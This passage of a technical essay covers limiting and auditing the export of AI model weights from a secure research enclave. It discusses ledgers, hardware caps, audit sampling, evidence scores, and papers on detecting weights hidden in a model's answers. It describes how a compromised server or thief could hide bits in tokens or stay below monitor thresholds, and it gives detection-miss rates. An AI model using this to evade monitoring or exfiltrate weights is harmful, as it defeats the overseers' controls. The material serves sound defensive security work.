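Sites that share an export limit can keep a single ledger, which each site must consult before releasing a file. Any site can then draw on the whole remaining balance, but none can export while its connection is down. Alternatively, the sites can divide the limit, for instance into 15 GB for one and 10 GB for the other, so that each can work alone. If one site needs more, the other can transfer part of its share, but it must deduct the amount before the first site adds it. Each transfer needs a unique number so that it can't be added twice.

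The connection that carries ledger traffic between the sites can also leak data. A compromised program that disguises 1 KB a minute as ledger traffic could send about 1.05 GB in 24 months to an accomplice who can read it. The operator should send short messages of fixed size, only when there is an export to record, and subtract their full capacity from the total, along with that of the other routes the ledger misses.

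Moving a ledger to a new computer needs similar care, because a counter built into the old computer may not move with the ledger. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) describes TALOS, a system that transfers the counter values with the program and shuts the program down if the values do not load correctly at the destination. The operator should also disable the old ledger before the new one can approve anything.

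### A limit on the wire

An intruder who takes over the ledger program can approve any file, so the last limit should work without that program, like the hardware caps in the draft SL5 standard. Suppose the line out of the enclave carries at most 1 GB a day, and the operator would discover a broken ledger within a week. At most 7 GB could then leave uncounted. With a fully used budget of 25 GB, the total would be 32 GB, about an eighth of the smallest useful copy. A cap of 100 MB a day would reduce the uncounted amount to 700 MB, but a 1 GB file would take ten days to send.

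A simple device could also count every byte on the line and disconnect it for good at, say, 26 GB. The extra gigabyte allows for addresses, error correction and files that the gate has to send twice. The device can't tell researchers apart or judge whether an export is reasonable, but if it has no connection for receiving commands, an intruder who controls the ledger program can't reset it over the network.

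### A sample entry and a month of exports

The entry below records a table of 500 accuracies that researcher C exported. The gate counts the export against every model that C's program could read, so the entry lists those models. The last field stores the previous entry's fingerprint, which makes it harder to alter the history unnoticed. If someone changes an old entry, its fingerprint changes and no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

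| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | 412 |
| Researcher, project, institution | C, project 8, institution 3 |
| Content | 500 accuracies to four decimals, in registered order |
| Models the program could read | The trillion-weight model only |
| Charge | 6,644 bits (831 bytes) |
| Reserved | 9 March, 09:40 |
| Review | Approved by reviewer 2, 9 March, 11:05 |
| Released | 9 March, 12:00 |
| Common balance before | 67,200,000,000 bits |
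| Common balance after | 67,199,993,356 bits |
| File fingerprint | 9f3c… |
| Fingerprint of entry 411 | 41d7… |

At the start of March, A has 1,000 MB left, B has 700 MB and C has 300 MB. A and B share a project with 1,100 MB left, while C's project has 1,300 MB. The common account holds 9,000 MB. Nobody else exports anything that month, and no institution reaches its cap. Amounts in the table are in MB, and balances are rounded.

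| March | Who | What happens | Change | Own balance | Project balance | Common balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | The gate reserves 600 for activations | −600 | 400 | 500 | 8,400 |
| 3 | B | The gate refuses a 600 file | 0 | 700 | 500 | 8,400 |
| 5 | A | The activations leave | 0 | 400 | 500 | 8,400 |
| 9 | C | The table of accuracies leaves | −0.0008 | 300 | 1,300 | 8,400 |
| 11 | B | The gate reserves 450 for a smaller file | −450 | 250 | 50 | 7,950 |
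| 13 | B | The reviewer rejects it and the gate refunds the reservation | +450 | 700 | 500 | 8,400 |
| 17 | C | The gate reserves 250 for activations | −250 | 50 | 1,050 | 8,150 |
| 19 | C | The transfer fails halfway | 0 | 50 | 1,050 | 8,150 |
| 20 | C | The gate sends the identical file again | 0 | 50 | 1,050 | 8,150 |
| 24 | B | A summary of 200 leaves | −200 | 500 | 300 | 7,950 |

The refusal on 3 March came from the project account, since B and the whole group both had enough budget left. Over the month, the common account fell by 1,050 MB, slightly more than the planned monthly average for all 60 researchers. Three files accounted for nearly all of it.

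## Checking that the ledger works

At the end of March, the invented enclave's ledger shows that 17 GB has left. A faulty or compromised gate could produce that figure even if a different amount had left, so an auditor has to test it against evidence that the gate does not control. The auditor needs access to the ledger, the gate's stored copies of the files and a separate counter on the line, and should not report to the people who run the gate.

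### Compare the wire with the ledger

The two totals differ even when every file that leaves has an entry. In March the ledger charged 1,050 MB. The line carried those files plus the 125 MB of researcher C's file that left before the first transfer failed, a total of 1,175 MB. If addresses and error correction add 3%, the counter should read about 1,210 MB. A reading of 1,500 MB would mean that about 290 MB left without an entry. A reading far below 1,210 MB also needs an explanation, since some files may have left on a disk instead.

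For this calculation, each entry must list the bytes sent as well as the charge, because a table that counts as 831 bytes may take up 3,500 bytes as text.

Even if the totals match, an intruder could have held back an approved file and sent another of the same length. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stronger check, meant for international agreements on AI. Devices on every cable out of a data centre compute fingerprints of the traffic, and an auditor can later demand the data behind any fingerprint. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. Nobody has tested the complete design yet.

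An enclave that releases at most 60 files a day sends no more than 43,800 in 24 months, so its auditor can compare every fingerprint with the ledger. That is much safer than sampling, because if one of the 43,800 were false, 3,200 random checks would have only a 7% chance of finding it.

When all the fingerprints match, the auditor knows that the recorded files left through this line. The match doesn't show that the charges were right, or that the line was the only way out.

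### Recompute a sample of charges

The auditor can recompute a charge from the gate's stored copy, using an independent copy of the public compressor or the list of permitted values. The result should match the ledger to the bit, and any difference is a failure.

It makes sense for the auditor to start with the largest files. In March, recomputing the charges for the three largest leaves only the 831-byte table unchecked. Over 24 months there may be too many medium-sized files to recompute every charge, in which case the auditor can draw a random sample.

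Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, developed a suitable method for company accounts. It estimates the misstated share of all the money,

*m* = Σ *wᵢ* × *fᵢ*

where *wᵢ* is transaction *i*'s share of the total reported value and *fᵢ* is the fraction of that transaction that is wrong. The auditor is more likely to draw large transactions than small ones. After each draw the method gives a range for *m*, and the auditor can stop as soon as the range is narrow enough. An AI system's guesses about which entries are wrong can speed this up, and the method learns to ignore them if they are useless.

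Shekhar and colleagues weight by reported value because they worry about companies that overstate their sales. In an export ledger the danger is a charge that is too low, so the auditor should make one change and weight each file by the bytes that crossed the wire. An auditor who sampled by charge would almost never draw a 2 MB file recorded as 831 bytes. If misrecorded files hold 2% of the bytes that crossed the wire, 149 draws have a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the 2% is a single file or thousands.

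A correct charge doesn't show what the file contains. Recomputing the charge also can't reveal a mistake in the rules for calculating it, such as a form that doesn't fix the order of the rows, because the auditor would repeat the mistake.

### Look for exports outside the ledger

The first two checks start from the ledger and the line that it covers, so to find other exports the auditor has to work backwards from what is already outside the enclave. The auditor can, for example, pick 50 figures from papers and talks by the enclave's researchers and trace each one to a ledger entry. The check fails if any figure has no entry, or if a researcher has a receipt for an export that the ledger does not list. Such a receipt may mean that someone has restored an old copy of the ledger.

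The auditor should also walk through the building with a list of every cable, disk and wireless device. An unexplained cable counts as a failure until someone explains it. Cankaya and colleagues assume that data can leave only through their monitored links, but warn that radio signals, power lines and even heat could carry data past them.

This check mostly catches carelessness, because a thief has no reason to publish stolen data. Finding nothing wrong in 50 figures is therefore weak evidence about files on a private disk.

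### Compare accounts for complementary files

Pooling may leave a pattern across accounts that isn't visible in any single file. For example, five researchers might each export a different fifth of a model's layers, or their files might all be the same length, with each one starting where the previous one ended. The auditor can search the stored copies for such patterns.

A broader test repeats the comparison that showed how much of a successor model came from an old one. Inside the enclave, the auditor compresses the weights once on their own and once with all the exports as a reference. If the exports reduce the smallest useful copy from 250 GB to 245 GB, they contain about 5 GB of that copy in a form the compressor can recognise.

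Two colleagues may divide the layers between them for a legitimate joint study, so a match is a reason to ask questions, not proof of theft. There are also many comparisons to make, since 60 accounts form 1,770 pairs and about 5.5 million groups of five. If each comparison had a 1% chance of a false match, the auditor would have about 18 pairs and 55,000 groups to investigate.

The comparison can't find encrypted pieces, because they look random and don't fit anything. It also reveals little about who controls the accounts, since false accounts don't have to export similar files. Only the common total covers both cases.

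### Run an authorised exercise

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the American standards agency, includes a control against the removal of data. Under this control, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration*, organisations should run exfiltration tests at a frequency they set themselves. For an enclave, the test should involve several people, because the common account is meant to limit pooling.

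The auditor creates a file of random data with a recognisable mark and no connection to the weights. Five approved testers from different institutions each try to export part of it, then try to combine the parts outside. In a replica of the enclave that holds no real weights, the auditor can set the common limit to 500 MB and give each tester 200 MB of the file. If the gate works, at most 500 MB of the 1,000 MB gets out, even when all five testers request an export in the same second. If the testers can rebuild more than 500 MB, the common account has failed.

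The replica may be configured differently from the real gate, so the auditor should repeat the exercise at the real gate with perhaps 10 MB of test data. The ledger must count these files as usual, because a thief could use an exemption for test data to hide stolen weights. The testers need written permission, and someone must be able to stop the exercise.

The exercise also tests the other checks. If the complementary-file search misses five marked pieces that fit together perfectly, it will miss subtler ones too. But a pass only shows that the checks caught the methods the testers tried, on the day of the test.

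### Adding up weak evidence

Many of these checks are inexact. A rerun may differ slightly because of rounding, and a wire counter may be off by a few megabytes. A patient thief can stay within such errors every month, so the auditor has to combine results across months. But repeated testing also increases the number of false accusations. If a monthly test has a 1% chance of wrongly accusing an honest researcher, testing 60 honest researchers for 24 months produces about 14 false accusations.

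A running evidence score avoids this. Suppose the auditor regularly reruns exports, and up to 10% of honest ones fail to match exactly. Each researcher's score starts at 1, and after every check the auditor multiplies it by

1 + λ × (*A* − *q*)

Here *A* is 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match, and *q* is the highest mismatch rate expected from an honest researcher, 0.1. The auditor chooses λ before seeing the result. With λ = 2, a mismatch multiplies the score by 2.8 and a match multiplies it by 0.8. For a researcher with a 10% mismatch rate, the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. If 30% of a researcher's exports fail to match, the score typically reaches 200 after about 35 checks, even though no single mismatch is strong evidence.

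Ville's inequality limits the share of honest researchers who ever trigger an alarm, however many years the auditor continues. If 1,000 honest researchers have scores that add up to 1,000, further checks do not increase that total on average. This remains true if the auditor freezes each score when it reaches 200, the alarm threshold. If more than five scores froze on average, they alone would add up to more than 1,000. So on average, at most five of the 1,000 researchers, or one in 200, ever trigger an alarm.

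With 60 researchers, the auditor can raise the alarm level from 200 to 12,000, which keeps the chance of *any* false alarm in the group at one in 200. The thief in the example then goes undetected for about 62 checks instead of 35.

Shekhar and colleagues use the same idea to estimate the misstated share. They keep a score against every possible value of *m* and discard those whose scores grow too large. *RiLACS* (2021) does this for elections, where officials can go on checking ballots after reaching a result without raising the risk of confirming a wrong one.

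### Rerunning a model's answers

The most developed use of such scores is in commercial services, where a compromised server may hide stolen data in a model's answers. An answer depends on the prompt, the weights, the settings and a random seed, so if the service records all of these, a trusted computer can work out what the answer should have been.

The match is rarely perfect. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt gave 80 different answers, even though the model always chose its most likely token. The order in which a computer adds rounded numbers can change the last digits, and after one token differs, the rest of the answer may differ too. *DiFR* avoids that problem by giving the trusted computer the original text and checking one token at a time. With the same seed, over 98% of the tokens then matched.

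Rinberg and colleagues use the same comparison, and they claim a slowdown of more than 200-fold for one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. They give the false-positive rate as below 1% in the abstract and as 0.01% in the introduction. The claimed slowdown depends on complete logs and on choosing answers to check at random, so that the thief can't predict the choice. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

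The check labels each token safe, suspicious or dangerous, but Rinberg and colleagues let the service decide how many bad tokens should raise an alarm. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tried the simplest rule, an alarm at the first dangerous token. (Warr is an author of both papers.) Within 250 answers, this rule flagged 98% to 100% of honest streams, depending on the model. It flagged none of the dishonest streams in the easier of two theft settings.

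The false alarms are less surprising given the number of tokens checked. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, 250 honest answers came to about 70,000 tokens, so one error in 10,000 tokens would produce about seven false flags. The result therefore counts against this alarm rule but does not refute the underlying limit on how much information a token can carry.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues replace the rule with a running evidence score. For each answer, they record whether it contains a mismatch, and whether the mismatch is too large to be a likely rounding error. They use seven levels of size, keep a score for each, and raise an alarm when the average of the seven scores reaches 200. This limits the chance of a false alarm to 0.5%, however long the monitoring runs. They allow another 0.5% for the possibility that they misjudged the honest mismatch rates, so the overall bound is 1%.

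The tests covered four models and used 1,000 streams of 250 answers per setting. In the easier setting, the thief did not know the random seed, and the score identified every dishonest stream. In the harder one, the thief knew the seed and could make the changes resemble honest rounding errors.

| Model | Easier setting: median answers before the alarm | Harder setting: hidden bits per token | Harder setting: streams caught |
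|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0.007 / 0.018 / 0.036 | 0% / 46% / 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 0.010 / 0.026 / 0.047 | 6% / 100% / 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0.010 / 0.024 / 0.046 | 0% / 0% / 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0.007 / 0.017 / 0.030 | 0% / 0% / 0% |

No honest stream set off the alarm. However, all the streams for a model and setting reuse the same 250 answers in different orders, so this is weak evidence about years of operation. The 1% bound depends on the proof, which assumes that prompts, model, hardware and software stay as they were during calibration. The proof also assumes that the server was not already compromised during calibration, because any theft under way would be treated as normal.

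The misses matter for a large service. If it sends 1,000 GB of text a day at 4 bytes per token, 0.03 bits per token comes to nearly 1 GB a day. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers of the maximum length in the tests. A longer test might have caught some of the missed streams, but not those whose mismatches stay below the assumed honest rate. With only 125 answers used to set the rates, even a kind of mismatch that never occurred in them gets an assumed rate of up to 5.6%.

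### Rerunning research exports

Both methods suit model answers because the recorded inputs almost completely determine the output. Research exports vary much more. The gate can save the code, data, seed, model version and hardware settings for each experiment, but some exports do not come from code.

| Export | What a rerun can confirm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Nearly every token | Why the researcher chose those prompts |
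| A table of accuracies | The scores, apart from a few answers that change | The choice of tests |
| Activations | Each number, up to rounding | The last digits and the choice of texts |
| A plot | The image, if the gate has the data and the plotting code | The choice of scale, colours and labels |
| A model trained in the enclave | The whole file, if the training is repeatable | The choice of training data |
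| Notes and labels written by a person | Nothing | Everything |

Rounding is a serious gap for activations, because a thief would hide data in the last digits. Karvonen and colleagues note that special software can make repeated runs identical on the same type of hardware, which would let the auditor compare every bit. They also developed compact fingerprints for activations. An auditor can use these to check that the activations fit a certain text, but not that the model wrote it.

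A perfect match does not show that the output is free of weights, because a program that copies a slice of the weights into a file will copy the same slice when the auditor reruns it. Rinberg and colleagues explicitly exclude this case, since their check offers no defence when the system is supposed to reveal the weights. In an enclave, researchers write their own programs and are allowed to read the weights, so a successful rerun should never reduce a charge. Rerunning a program can still expose an intruder who altered the results after the program produced them.

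The evidence score is also harder to use here because a researcher may export a dozen files, each from a different experiment, whereas model answers come in thousands under similar conditions. Mismatch rates from one kind of work may not apply to another, and if they don't, the guarantee against false alarms no longer holds.

An outside auditor may not be allowed to see the weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) tests cryptographic proofs that let someone check a model's computation without seeing its weights. For one answer from a model with 70 billion weights, producing the proof took 13.9 hours and checking it took 46 seconds, and the proof covered only five of 163 parts of the computation. Until such proofs are much faster to produce, the auditor will have to work inside the enclave. The auditor's report then counts as an export. A list of 50 passes and failures is 50 bits, but free-text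 comments have to be counted in the ledger like anyone else's.

### A limit and an alarm

The lifetime total is a hard limit on how many bits can leave the enclave, and it holds even if nobody notices a theft. An evidence score is a statistical alarm that may reveal a theft early, but it doesn't limit how much a thief can take while staying below its detection threshold.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token remain available to a thief after the check by Rinberg and colleagues. In a data centre with 200,000 processors, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that adds up to 40 million bits a second, enough to carry out a 1 TB model in under three days. In this worst case, every processor is busy and the thief controls every answer. The same theft would take 1,000 days over a line limited to 1 GB a day, but no large commercial service could operate with so little capacity.

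The check can limit the number of hidden bits if the service holds back every answer until it passes. At each position, the thief can choose only among the tokens that the check would accept, so the number of hidden bits is at most the logarithm of the number of those tokens, just as with a table of permitted values. If the service releases answers first and checks a sample later, the check can only detect a leak, not limit it.

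An alarm is most useful when the hard limit has failed. If an intruder disables the ledger and daily checks take 35 days to raise the alarm, 35 GB could leave over a line capped at 1 GB a day. While the ledger works, an intruder the alarm misses can take at most what remains of the 25 GB.

Because an alarm can be wrong, the first response should be easy to reverse. Rinberg and colleagues suggest lowering a suspect user's output limit while people investigate. In the enclave, the operator could cut the daily cap from 1 GB to 100 MB and ask the researcher for an explanation. Honest colleagues would wait longer for their files, but nobody would lose any budget.
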